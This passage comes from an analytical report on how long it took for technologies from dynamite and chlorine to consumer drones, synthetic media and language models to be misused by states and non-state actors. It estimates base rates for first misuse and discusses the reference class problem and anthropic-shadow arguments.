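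ISWAP's attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, with 384 deaths, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, but this doesn't establish that AI caused the increase. Training in AI had begun in 2023, so the group was already using it in 2024. The Islamic State was also sending its affiliates trainers with experience of drones and other weapons, which could account for some of the increase. AI companies say that their safeguards have improved since 2024, and Juelich's study did not test the newer ones.

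### How company disclosures shape the record

Much of the evidence about hacking and weapons work comes from the companies whose products people misused. An AI company can read requests that police would never see, but what the public learns depends on what the company looks for, what it catches and what it chooses to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is. The company had also published three such reports in 2025, so some of the apparent growth in misuse may be due to increased reporting.

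People who run freely downloadable models on their own computers leave no record with any company. Skilled attackers may also be better at avoiding detection. Goldstein and Sastry warn that if undetected cases differ systematically from detected ones, collecting more public cases could worsen the bias.

Companies have mixed motives for disclosing misuse. A report is embarrassing, but it can also advertise how powerful the product is and how carefully the company monitors it. WDBO pointed out that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that its report appeared two days after one of its researchers announced he was resigning over the industry's conduct. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that nobody can verify what Anthropic says.

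That complaint is fair for many of the cases, though outsiders have confirmed parts of some. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described how the suspected Russian group reached its targets through hotel internet connections. Outsiders are more likely to be able to confirm hacking, because it leaves traces on victims' computers, than a conversation about a virus, which only the company and the user have seen.

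### Dates for synthetic media and language models

AI has no single starting date, so the table treats synthetic media (generated images, video and voices) and language models separately. Synthetic media date from 2014, when researchers introduced a method that soon produced realistic faces. Software for making deepfakes reached the public in late 2017. For language models, the table uses 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2 produced coherent paragraphs, and 2022, when ChatGPT made such models usable without technical skill.

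The table leaves out military systems for choosing targets, because armies developed them as weapons from the start. Including them would change its answer on mass harm. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The army described it as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If help with choosing targets counts, then by 2023 AI had contributed to mass harm by a state, in the same loose sense that radio did at Tsushima.

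The non-state group ISWAP has killed more than 100 people since it began using AI, but nobody has established how many of them would have survived if it had not used AI. No single AI-enabled fraud on record comes near a billion dollars, and the full cost of the recent data thefts is unknown. The threshold for mass harm is also defined only by deaths and money, so it leaves out the harm done by sexual deepfakes.

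| | Synthetic media | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration date | 2014 | 2019 |
| Availability date | 2017 | 2022 |
| First harmful use by a state | By 2020 (6 years; 3 from availability) | By early 2024 (5 years; 2 from availability) |
| First harmful use by a non-state actor | 2017, individuals (3 years; less than 1 from availability) | By 2023 (4 years; 1 from availability) |
| First mass harm by a state | None established by December 2026 (at least 12 years; 9 from availability) | None established by December 2026 (at least 7 years; 4 from availability) |
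| First mass harm by a non-state actor | None established by December 2026 (at least 12 years; 9 from availability) | None established by December 2026 (at least 7 years; 4 from availability) |

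## How long misuse took, who began it and how much harm it did

The table collects the dates from the six case histories. For each harmful event, it gives two lags in years, the first counted from demonstration and the second from availability. A plus sign marks a case still censored in December 2026, a question mark marks an entry that depends on a disputed judgement, and a dash means there is no usable date. For many events, the year given is the latest in which they could have happened.

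| Technology | Demonstrated | Available | First state use | First non-state use | First state mass harm | First non-state mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | 1867 | c. 1868 | 1870 (3; 2) | 1875 (8; 7) | – | 1906? (39; 38) |
| Chlorine | 1774 | c. 1890 | 1915 (141; 25) | 1990 (216; 100) | 1915 (141; 25) | None (252+; 136+) |
| Nerve agents | 1936 | Never | 1984 (48) | 1994 (58) | 1988 (52) | None (90+) |
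| Crewed aircraft | 1903 | c. 1909 | 1911 (8; 2) | 1926? (23; 17) | 1916 (13; 7) | 2001 (98; 92) |
| Consumer drones | 2010 | 2013 | 2017 (7; 4) | 2016 (6; 3) | 2023 (13; 10) | 2017? (7; 4) |
| Radio signalling | 1896 | c. 1906 | 1904 (8; before sale) | – | 1905? (9; before sale) | – |
| Broadcasting | c. 1920 | c. 1920, licensed | 1933 (13; 13) | – | 1994? (74; 74) | 2014? (94; 94) |
| Encryption, for concealment | 1977 | 1991 | – | 1995 (18; 4) | – | – |
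| Encryption, for extortion | 1977 | 1991 | 2017 (40; 26) | 2006 (29; 15) | 2017? (40; 26) | 2024 (47; 33) |
| Natural disease agents | 1876 | c. 1890 | 1940 (64; 50) | 1910 (34; 20) | 1942 (66; 52) | 2001, by cost (125; 111) |
| Engineered pathogens | 1973 | 1975 | None (53+; 51+) | None (53+; 51+) | None (53+; 51+) | None (53+; 51+) |
| Synthetic media | 2014 | 2017 | 2020 (6; 3) | 2017 (3; 0) | None (12+; 9+) | None (12+; 9+) |
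| Language models | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 (5; 2) | 2023 (4; 1) | None (7+; 4+) | None (7+; 4+) |

Two of the aircraft dates are uncertain. A June 1916 press report in Papers Past gave the death toll of the French raid on Karlsruhe as 120, but the German statement printed in the New Zealand Herald's *Air Raid on Karlsruhe* (1916) gave it as 42. If the German figure is right, aeroplanes first caused mass harm on June 13, 1917, when 20 German bombers killed 162 people in London, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). That would lengthen the lag by only a year. The date for non-state bombing could be much earlier. In 1913 a pilot working for Mexican rebels tried to bomb government gunboats at Guaymas. The rebels controlled the state government of Sonora, so they are a borderline case of a non-state group, but counting them would cut the lag from 23 years to 10.

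### How far the lags spread

The time from a technology's demonstration to its first harmful use by anyone ranges from 3 years, for dynamite and synthetic media, to 141 years, for chlorine. Measured from when the technology became available, the range is less than a year to about 25 years. This second range excludes nerve agents, which were never sold, and radio signalling, which navies used against each other before the public could buy a radio.

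Some of this narrowing is bound to happen, because a technology usually goes on sale after somebody has shown that it works. Chlorine accounts for most of the rest. Without it, the longest lag among the technologies that people could buy falls from 34 years to 20, a much smaller change. The choice of starting date hardly matters for engineered pathogens, since the minimum lag is 53 years by one count and 51 by the other. It doesn't shorten the lag much for September 11 either, which came 92 years after private buyers could first order an aeroplane.

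The recent technologies in the table seem to have been misused faster than the old ones, partly because of the starting dates chosen. The count for drones starts with a consumer product, although remote-controlled aircraft flew before the Second World War. A technology demonstrated in 2014 also can't have a lag of more than 12 years. The table leaves out recent technologies that nobody has misused.

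### Whether states or others came first

As far as the record shows, states were the first to misuse dynamite, chlorine, nerve agents and crewed aircraft, and they began both harmful uses of radio. Non-state actors were the first to misuse natural disease agents, encryption for extortion, consumer drones and the two kinds of AI. Nobody is known to have attacked people with an engineered pathogen, although the Soviet Union had a programme to develop such weapons almost as soon as genetic engineering existed.

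States were the first to misuse dynamite only because ordinary warfare counts as misuse here. Otherwise, the first would have been a lone insurance fraudster. The order for drones and language models could also easily change, because the two dates are only about a year apart in each case.

Every technology that states were the first to misuse dates from 1936 or earlier, and most of the others date from 1977 or later. Vision of Humanity's *Emerging technologies and terrorists* describes a similar shift, from military technology developed in closed systems to innovation open to anyone. But dynamite, chlorine and the aeroplane were all on open sale before the First World War, so openness can't be the only difference. The later technologies are software or cheap electronics, and the buyer gets a complete working tool. Someone who bought chlorine in 1900 still had to work out how to get a large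 amount of it to the victims.

Controlled access helps explain why states led in the misuse of nerve agents and of broadcasting, which governments licensed. Lack of skill is a plausible reason why nobody outside a government has used an engineered pathogen. Cost explains less than one might expect, since chlorine and surplus aeroplanes were cheap.

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, summarises Cronin's view that most violent groups adopt a technology only after it has crossed thresholds of cost, availability, testing and ease of use. Chlorine had crossed the first three by 1915, when the German army tested it publicly, but no non-state group used it in war for another 75 years. It was hard to use, and it didn't suit what small groups wanted to do. The attacker's purpose seems to matter about as much as the price of the tool. Disease agents suited individual poisoners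 before they suited armies, and extortion held little attraction for most governments, which can raise money through taxes.

### First use and mass harm

Most first uses did little damage. Gavotti's grenades are not known to have killed anyone, and the Islamic State's first successful armed drone killed two people. Chlorine is the clearest exception, because the German army released it by the ton from the start. The Bremerhaven bomb is another exception. The Mariners' Museum's *SS Mosel and insurance fraud* (2017) gives a death toll of over 80, which implies that most of the missing had died.

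States that went on to cause mass harm usually did so within about six years of a state's first harmful use, as with aircraft (five years) and nerve agents (four). Broadcasting took 61 years, but the first harmful use and the mass harm were the work of different governments on different continents. Non-state actors took much longer. Extortionists took about 18 years, and 75 years passed between the gangsters' air raid in Illinois and September 11. Drones may be an exception, if one accepts the disputed entry for 2017.

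Two of the firm dates in the last column, the anthrax letters and the attack on Change Healthcare, qualify only because of their financial cost. September 11 is the only undisputed entry by deaths alone, though a row for high explosives in general would add the bombing of airliners. So few cases qualify by deaths partly because the criminals had limited means, and partly because most of them wanted money or the death of a particular person, and killing a hundred strangers would not have helped them get either.

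### War as a common cause

Several of the dates in the table fall in the First World War. German airships began bombing British towns in January 1915, German troops released chlorine that April, and German agents started infecting horses with anthrax and glanders the same year. French aeroplanes bombed Karlsruhe in 1916. All the major armies and navies were using radio by then. These technologies had all been usable for some time before 1915, except perhaps the long-range bomber.

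The lags that end in those years therefore reflect European diplomacy as much as chemistry or aviation. If the war had begun ten years earlier, chlorine's lag would probably have been about ten years shorter, even with the same technology. The cases are also not independent, because a single political event ended several of the lags.

The same is true more widely of the state column, which gives a date of first use in eleven rows. In seven of them, the first use took place during a war that had started for other reasons. States first used dynamite in the Franco-Prussian War, radio signalling in the Russo-Japanese War, crewed aircraft in the Italian invasion of Libya and nerve agents in the Iran–Iraq War. The four exceptions are broadcasting, extortion, synthetic media and language models, all of which do harm through information. A government can use those in peacetime with less risk of starting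 a war. But states at war do not automatically use every available weapon, as their restraint over gas in Europe after 1939 shows.

### Countermeasures and easier substitutes

Defenders also affected the timing, though seldom for long. British pilots struggled to set German airships on fire until new explosive and incendiary ammunition arrived. 1914-1918-online's *London, Bombing of* reports that they first shot one down over British soil in September 1916, about 20 months after the raids began. Only nine airship raids reached Britain in the last two years of the war.

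The new ammunition worked very well against airships, but the German army replaced them with aeroplanes, which were deadlier. The airships killed 557 people in about 51 raids, or about 11 per raid, according to the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books (2017). The aeroplane campaign that began in May 1917 killed 836 in 52 raids, or about 16 per raid.

In *How Changing Technology Affects Security*, the security technologist Schneier (2012) argues that defenders tend to be late because institutions generally take longer than criminals to adopt new technology. A bank robber who wanted a getaway car could just get one, while a police department had to agree that it needed a car, find the budget, choose a model and train its officers. Schneier adds that criminals had organized online within about a decade of the internet's commercialization, and that police spent most of a decade catching up.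 His exceptions include fingerprinting, which helped police but not criminals, and radio, which he thinks helped police patrols more than it helped the people they were chasing.

Some technologies went unused because attackers had easier options. Engelsberg Ideas' *Keeping it simple* finds no clear correlation between the cost or complexity of a terrorist attack and its effect. In Nice in 2016, a man drove a truck into a crowd and killed 86 people, more than six times as many as Aum Shinrikyo killed with sarin in the Tokyo subway. An attacker who knows this has little reason to spend years on chemistry, unless part of the aim is to cause the fear that comes with a strange weapon.

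### The extremist computer network of 1984

An enthusiast can also adopt a technology early and get little from it if the things that would make it useful are missing. In 1984 Louis Beam, a former Ku Klux Klan leader in Texas, launched the Aryan Nations Liberty Net, named after the white supremacist group he had joined. It was a bulletin board system, a computer that people could dial into by telephone to read and leave messages. The first public system of this kind had opened in Chicago six years earlier, in 1978. Another neo-Nazi, George Dietz, seems to have opened a board slightly before Beam did.

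Beam wanted small, separate cells to carry on an armed struggle without a chain of command that the police could infiltrate, and he needed a way for them to communicate. *Online Extremism Is Decades in the Making* (Hoffman and Ware, 2024) reports that he took a year to get the network running and that it was slow and carried only text. A basic Apple computer cost $1,260 in 1983. Fewer than one American in ten owned a computer in 1984, according to CREST, and many of Beam's allies were sceptical when he travelled the country promoting the idea.

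The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that combats antisemitism, warned about such networks in 1985. ADL's *The Web of Hate* (1996) called the warning prescient but acknowledged that the early effort had "floundered" because of expensive equipment, primitive software, the skill needed to keep a system running and the cost of long-distance calls. By 1996 those obstacles were disappearing, and anyone with a computer and modem could get online in much of the United States for less than a dollar a day. Richard Butler, the leader of Aryan Nations, told The Spokesman-Review for its 1995 article *Hate Groups Preach On-Line* that the group had once run a board for "a couple of months" but no longer had the skills to do it.

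Winter (2019) concludes in *Online Hate* that the American far right did not take up the internet quickly, effectively or widely. Its main groups kept relying on magazines, books and meetings. Stormfront, generally considered the first far-right website, opened in 1995. Its founder had learned about computers in prison. The site had 11,000 members in 2003 and more than 133,000 registered users in 2008, about 20,000 of whom were known to post actively. Large-scale use therefore came roughly two decades after Beam's network.

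Winter also notes that uptake was greater in Canada and Europe, where laws against hate speech were stricter. This fits the argument about substitutes. An American could legally receive racist magazines by post, so a slow computer network offered few advantages. A Canadian could use the network to get material that customs officers would have seized.

Hoffman and Ware see the network as arguably the start of terrorists' use of digital communications. That is compatible with Winter's account, because a first use can be historically important without having much immediate effect. CREST offers only thin evidence of a larger effect. It points out that Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, had owned two Commodore 64s, the kind of computer Beam used, but millions of other people owned one, and Winter traces McVeigh's inspiration to a printed novel.

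### McQuade's theory of technology crime waves

The criminologist McQuade, in *Technology-enabled Crime, Policing and Security*, offers a general account of what happens after a first misuse. A *new crime* is a radically new abuse of technology that the police do not understand and the law may not forbid. As others copy it, it becomes *adaptive crime*, which people recognize and can partly prosecute under existing laws. Once legislators have passed specific laws and the police know what to do, it becomes *ordinary crime*. McQuade calls the whole sequence a technology crime wave, and he proposes a formula for its size:

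M = (C × I × D) / (R × U)

C is the complexity of the crime, I is its intensity (harm and public outrage), and D is how often and how widely it occurs. R and U measure how well people recognize and understand it. A crime wave is therefore larger when the crime is complex, harmful and widespread, and smaller when the authorities recognize and understand it.

Hijacking spread by imitation and then fell sharply, which seems to fit the pattern, but McQuade misdates its start. He presents D. B. Cooper's 1971 hijacking as a new crime with no name and no law against it. Hijackers had already seized dozens of American aircraft in the previous three years, and Congress had made aircraft piracy a federal crime in 1961. The law therefore came before the wave of hijackings, and passenger screening did much to end it. Poison gas is an even clearer exception to the expected order of misuse first and law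 second, since diplomats banned gas projectiles 16 years before the attack at Ypres.

Ransomware is harder for the theory to explain. The police and the public have understood it for years, and extortion has always been illegal, yet gangs claimed more victims in 2025 than ever. McQuade could answer that ransomware has become an ordinary crime, and ordinary crimes persist. If so, the theory is consistent with both a decline and continued growth, and forecasters can't use it to predict which will happen.

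McQuade's formula counts much the same thing twice, as C and U, because he defines complexity partly by whether experts can explain a crime to each other. It also gives absurd results for attacks that nobody notices. When the Rajneeshees poisoned salad bars in Oregon, officials did not recognize a crime for a year, so R was close to zero and the formula would have given a small attack an enormous magnitude. McQuade describes the concepts as preliminary and didn't apply the formula to data. He usefully draws attention to a lag that the table does not measure, the one between a new abuse and an effective response.

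### Whether the balance between attack and defence changes

Maxwell Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* is more optimistic. It argues that new technology has seldom upset the *offence–defence balance*, the relative ease of attacking and defending, for long. Computing became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, but hackers did not take over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome fell about a millionfold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. From 1400 to 2013, the death rate from war varied a great deal from year to year but had almost no long-run trend.

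Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invading army must hold the land it takes, and hackers need to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier may therefore barely change the relative power of the two sides.

The war deaths are the weakest part of this argument. O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that the balance is between two particular opponents and that a global death rate doesn't measure it. When defence is strong, wars can drag on and kill more people, as in the trenches of the First World War. Commenters on Tabarrok's essay suggest that the death rate mostly reflects how many losses a society will bear before it gives up. They also point out that the graph's logarithmic scale makes a tenfold rise in deaths look small.

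O'Keefe sees a worrying trend in the same data, because wars that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 in a year appear only after 1600. That may be partly because earlier catastrophes are missing from the record, which Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) acknowledges is incomplete for the distant past and for places outside Europe. One reader of O'Keefe's reply adds that wars may not have become more destructive for the countries fighting them. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the population but barely raised the global death rate, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet.

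The case histories are a better test than the death rate of whether the balance between attack and defence changes, and they show that it does. In the air war over Britain, it shifted toward defence in 1916 and back toward attack within a year. Encryption brought a more lasting change. In the Second World War, teams of mathematicians could read an enemy's coded messages, but PGP later gave ordinary people encryption that was extremely hard to break. Without that change, far fewer people would have trusted the internet with their money. So the small share of online business lost to crime doesn't prove that the balance stayed the same, because people put valuable things online only after they could protect them.

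A technology may not have a single balance between attack and defence. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* defines the balance as the ratio of the cost of attacking to the cost of defending, and argues that it depends on the opponents, their aims and the terrain. Whether encryption favours attack or defence, for example, depends on who holds the key. It protects a shop's customers, but it also lets an extortionist lock a hospital out of its own records.

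Tabarrok's conclusion still fits much of the table. Few non-state actors have caused mass harm with any of these technologies, even after decades of access. But his explanation works best for states and large criminal businesses, which have something to lose. The September 11 hijackers held no territory and did not expect to survive, so they had little need for a defence.

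## What can be inferred from so few cases

Forecasters have to turn the lags into a probability, such as the chance that someone outside a government will misuse a new technology within ten years of its demonstration. Estimates range from about 20 to 34 percent, depending on the choice of cases and starting dates, and biases in the record could put the true figure well outside that range.

### A worked estimate

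Non-state actors first misused dynamite 8 years after it was demonstrated, crewed aircraft after 23 years, public-key encryption for extortion after 29 and nerve agents after 58. As far as anyone knows, nobody has attacked people with an engineered pathogen in the 53 years since that technology was demonstrated, so this fifth case is censored, meaning it gives only a minimum delay.

The simplest method is to count how many of the five technologies were misused within ten years. Only dynamite was, which gives 20 percent. But this count discards most of the information, because it treats a lag of 11 years the same as a lag of 58.

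A better method assumes that every technology has the same small chance of a first misuse in every year, called the rate, *r*. The chance of getting through *t* years without misuse is then e^(−rt). A technology that someone misused after *t* years contributes r × e^(−rt) to the likelihood of the whole record, and a censored one contributes only e^(−rt). Multiplying the five together gives

r⁴ × e^(−171r)

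where 171 is the sum of all the years of waiting (8 + 23 + 29 + 58 + 53). This is largest when r = 4/171, or 2.3 percent a year. The chance of misuse within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.23), or about 21 percent.

So the best estimate of the rate is the number of first misuses divided by the total years of waiting. Engineered pathogens add 53 years to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. Leaving them out because "nothing has happened yet" would give 29 percent. The table shows the results of other choices.

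| Cases and starting date | First misuses | Years of waiting | Yearly rate | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five technologies, from demonstration | 4 | 171 | 2.3% | 21% |
| The same, without engineered pathogens | 4 | 118 | 3.4% | 29% |
| The five plus radio, if Maskelyne's prank counts | 5 | 178 | 2.8% | 24% |
| The five without nerve agents, from demonstration | 3 | 113 | 2.7% | 23% |
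| The five without nerve agents, from availability | 3 | 90 | 3.3% | 28% |
| All eleven technologies with a usable non-state entry, from demonstration | 10 | 452 | 2.2% | 20% |
| The eleven without chlorine, from demonstration | 9 | 236 | 3.8% | 32% |
| The eleven without nerve agents, from availability | 9 | 218 | 4.1% | 34% |

Measuring the wait from when each technology became available means dropping nerve agents, which never went on sale. For the four technologies that remain, the later start raises the ten-year chance only from 23 to 28 percent. It matters more in the larger set of eleven, mainly because of chlorine, for which the wait was 216 years from its discovery but 100 from the time factories sold it in bulk. Chlorine accounts for almost half the total years of waiting in that set, so the choice of whether to count from its discovery in an eighteenth-century laboratory changes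 the ten-year chance by 12 percentage points.

Even if every assumption were right, four events would be too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for the five technologies runs from about 0.6 to 6 percent a year, or a 6 to 45 percent chance over ten years.

### What 53 years without an attack can rule out

For engineered pathogens alone, dividing events by years gives a rate of zero, which is not a credible estimate. It's more useful to ask how high the rate could be without making 53 years with no attack surprising. At a rate of *r* a year, the chance of such a period is e^(−53r), which falls to 5 percent when 53r is about 3. The rate is therefore below 3/53, or 5.7 percent a year, with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and for any event that has not yet happened, it gives an upper bound of three divided by the number of trials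 or years.

The upper bound of 5.7 percent a year is weak, because a rate that high would mean a 43 percent chance of an attack in the next ten years. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take 300 years without an attack. The 53 years without one also aren't strong evidence that engineered pathogens differ from the other four technologies, because at the rate of those four there would still be a 17 percent chance of waiting that long or longer.

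Forecasters who need a best guess rather than a ceiling sometimes use a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. It adds two imaginary years to the real record, one with an attack and one without, which gives a probability of 1/55, or 1.8 percent, for an attack in the next year and about 16 percent for the next ten. The rule sensibly avoids an estimate of zero, but the 1 in the numerator comes entirely from the imaginary year with an attack.

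Both rules also assume that someone would have noticed an attack, and that a year without a known attack is as much evidence about the danger in 1975 as in 2025. Only a few laboratories could have engineered anything in 1975. If the count starts in 1986, when Jackson and colleagues found people with little skill using the basic technique, there are only 40 years without a known attack, and the bound rises to 7.5 percent.

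We can learn very little from the absence of cases when a technology is newer. Language models have been easily available for four years, with no established case of a non-state actor using them to cause mass harm. For so few years, the exact calculation is better than the rule of three, and it excludes only a yearly chance above about 53 percent.

### Why a constant rate is doubtful

Rates of misuse can change abruptly. By Landes's count, hijackings outside the United States were about thirteen times as frequent from 1968 to 1972 as in the seven years before. Ransomware attacks also rose sharply once criminals could collect ransoms safely. In both cases, an accurate estimate of the rate in the quiet years would soon have been far too low.

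The lags also fit a constant rate poorly. At the estimated rate of 2.2 percent a year, about two of the eleven technologies should have been misused within ten years, but four were. A wait as long as chlorine's should happen in fewer than one in a hundred cases. Having more short lags than expected, along with a very long one, suggests that some technologies are easier to misuse than others and that no single rate describes them all.

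If so, a long period without misuse is ambiguous. A technology that has gone fifty years without misuse is more likely to be hard to misuse, so our estimate of the danger should fall the longer this lasts. But the technology could also lack a necessary complement, as ransomware once did, in which case the danger will jump when the complement arrives. I don't see how the length of the period alone could tell us which is true.

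The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) records a workshop at which one participant said that calculations about rare events have to be repeated because the systems behind them keep changing. Another complained that the statistical methods under discussion ignored structure in the data, such as which cities terrorists attack. Both remarks apply here. A forecaster learns more from knowing why criminals could not collect ransoms in 1996 than from counting the years without incident.

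### How cases enter the record

The estimates also depend on how each case came to be counted, and the case histories cover only technologies with notorious misuses.

One check is to compare these cases with a list drawn up for another purpose. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar chose 24 general-purpose technologies for their economic effects, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Their list includes the aeroplane and biotechnology but not dynamite, poison gas, radio or cryptography. It also includes lean production, a way of running factories with little waste or spare stock, and it's hard to think of a case where someone used that to attack people. If two such technologies, each with 75 years without misuse, were added to the original five, the ten-year chance of misuse would fall from 21 to 12 percent.

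But the economists' list also includes bronze and iron, which became weapons so early that nobody can measure the lag. For a technology like mass production, which armed both sides in two world wars, a "first misuse" is hardly a separate event. Some technologies are missing from histories of misuse because nobody misused them, and others because it makes little sense to ask when their misuse began.

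Recent technologies raise a different problem, called truncation, because those misused quickly are more likely to be in the record. Consumer drones, synthetic media and language models have non-state lags of 6, 3 and 4 years, and adding them to the original five would raise the ten-year chance from 21 to 32 percent. If criminals will first misuse a technology in 2035 that was demonstrated in 2014, its 21-year lag can't be counted yet, and few people would think to enter it as a censored case. The data on the 22 laboratory techniques had the same problem. If the record also included three twelve-year-old technologies that nobody had misused, the ten-year chance would fall from 32 to 27 percent.

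Unrecognized attacks bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose someone attacked people with an engineered pathogen in 2003 and nobody realized it was an attack, just as the Rajneeshees' poisonings in Oregon went unrecognized for a year. Engineered pathogens would then have a lag of 30 years instead of at least 53, and the estimate for the five technologies would rise from 21 to 29 percent.

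Failed attempts matter most for the dates of mass harm. If Alexander Keith's bomb had gone off at sea as he planned, non-state actors would probably have caused mass harm with dynamite after 8 years, and the table of lags would not include the doubtful entry of 39, even though dynamite's chemistry and price would have been the same. Forecasters can learn more from a short record by asking how easily each failed attempt could have succeeded, although it's easier to imagine a disaster than to estimate how probable it was.

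Finally, the cases are not independent. The First World War ended several of the states' lags at once. Among non-state actors, Aum Shinrikyo sets the date for nerve agents and helps set the one for concealment. If Aum had never formed and no other group had used a nerve agent since, nerve agents would be a censored case of 90 years, and the estimate for the five technologies would drop from 21 to 14 percent. The confidence interval does not reflect this dependence because it treats each first misuse as an independent draw.

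### Choosing a reference class

Suppose a company releases a program that designs proteins, and a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that someone will misuse it within ten years. The program is software, so the forecaster could compare it with the tools for concealment, extortion, synthetic media and language. Those four cases had four first misuses in a combined 54 years of waiting, which gives a ten-year chance of 52 percent. But the program is also a tool for making biological agents, so the forecaster could instead compare it with chlorine, nerve agents, natural disease agents and engineered pathogens. Those cases had three first misuses in a combined 361 years, which gives 8 percent.

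Venn found this difficulty with John Smith, who was English and had consumption. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that most accounts of probability have a version of it, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief, though philosophers often treat it as a problem only for accounts that define probability as a frequency. He thinks an account can escape only if it restricts which probabilities to adopt so little that it no longer guides anyone.

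Hájek separates the question of what probabilities are from the question of which ones to use. He answers the first by saying that a probability is always relative to some condition. On that view, 8 percent and 52 percent don't contradict each other, since 8 percent is the chance given that the program is a biological tool and 52 percent is the chance given that it is software. He concedes that this leaves the second question open, so the forecaster still has to decide which number to act on.

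Planners have a working method for this, called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces it to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The planner finds a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their results, and then moves the estimate for the new project toward the average of the class. Kahneman's own example is a team he joined to write a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them then recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. The team took eight. (The teams that never finished are the ones a careless count would leave out.)

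The method has a good record with railways and bridges, where planners can look up many finished projects. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that this "outside view" is much more likely to be realistic than a forecast built from the project's details. It also warns that the method can miss extreme outcomes without precedent. People worried about misuse care most about those outcomes.

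When several classes seem reasonable, a forecaster can average their results. For the protein program, averaging the software and biological classes gives 30 percent, and including the figure for all eleven technologies gives 27. The average is less sensitive to any one choice of class, but it doesn't show how far apart the classes are, and someone who wanted a lower number could get one by adding another class of slow technologies.

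The last step is to adjust for what is special about the case. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast, includes a prompt for this procedure. The model names a reference class and a base rate, then lists reasons why the true probability might be higher or lower. The prompt recommends a narrow class, as long as the forecaster can still trust the base rate. For a question about whether a particular democracy will go to war, for example, it suggests the rate for democracies rather than for all countries.

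For misuse, there is little evidence of how large the adjustments should be. The protein program might be free to download, which raises the chance of misuse, but its users would still need a laboratory, which lowers it. A common rule of thumb in statistics calls for about ten events for every factor being estimated. The record has ten first misuses by non-state actors, enough to study one factor, but cost, skill, secrecy and the attacker's purpose all seem to matter.

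Some statisticians are more hopeful. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions at once, as an insurer or a machine-learning system does, because statistical tools can then reduce the errors across the whole set. The paper accepts that these tools can't solve the problem for an individual case, which is what forecasts of misuse are nearly always about.

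*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a government restricting people's freedom, for example by limiting open releases of AI models, owes them a justification that doesn't rest on beliefs they could reasonably reject. A restriction based on an average of 8 and 52 percent would be hard to justify by that standard. The average could still help someone decide which risks to examine first.

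### Catastrophes that leave no observers

A record could also mislead because nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the past will look safer to any surviving observer than it was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) works out how large this effect might be for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions.

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe with probability P, which humanity survives with probability Q. They take P as 0.5 and Q as 0.1. Imagine a thousand planets like Earth. The catastrophe strikes 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. People are therefore alive on 550 planets, and only 50 of the 550, or one in eleven, have a catastrophe in their past. The true chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times higher. The general formula for this factor is

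(1 − P + PQ) / Q

and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that the historical record can give us no confidence at all about events that would certainly have wiped us out.

Some researchers have tried to get around the problem with evidence from elsewhere. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* uses the dates when planets formed. If something often sterilized whole regions of space, most observers should be on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. According to Ćirković and colleagues, this puts the rate of the most destructive such event below one per billion years.

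Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. The factor of 5.5 applies when survivors already know the true rate and want to predict how many catastrophes they will find in their past. Survivors who are estimating the rate must also count their own survival as evidence. Survival is more likely where catastrophes are rare, so it points to a lower rate and cancels the upward correction. Once a geologist has counted the past eruptions, the chance that life survived them all depends on how deadly each one was, not on how often eruptions occur. Life's survival therefore adds no information about the rate beyond the count itself, and the historical frequency can be used uncorrected.

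One reply is that we could not have observed anything else. Thomas answers it by imagining a Martian who watches Earth and would exist whatever happened here. The Martian and the geologist have the same facts about Earth's eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar argument with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in a thousand and the other fires once in a thousand. A player who survives the first round should keep the same gun for the second, because players who keep it survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in a thousand games. Someone who thought survival proved nothing, because dead players can't observe the outcome, would have no reason to keep the gun. The essay finds that the shadow reappears only if we compare ourselves solely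 with observers at the same point in their planet's history, which is an arbitrary choice. One reader defended the effect in a comment, arguing that survivors should calculate only with histories that contain survivors, but later withdrew the defence.

The Cold War is the closest example to deliberate harm. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* argues that its peaceful end is evidence that the danger of nuclear war was lower, although people sometimes say it tells us nothing because we would not be here if it had gone badly. The essay imagines two equally likely worlds, one where a cold war has a 99 percent chance of causing extinction and one where the chance is 10 percent. Survival had a 1 percent chance in the dangerous world and a 90 percent chance in the safer one, so the odds are now 90 to 1 that we live in the safer one. The essay shows that the two leading theories of how to reason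 about one's own existence both give this answer, although they disagree on many puzzles.

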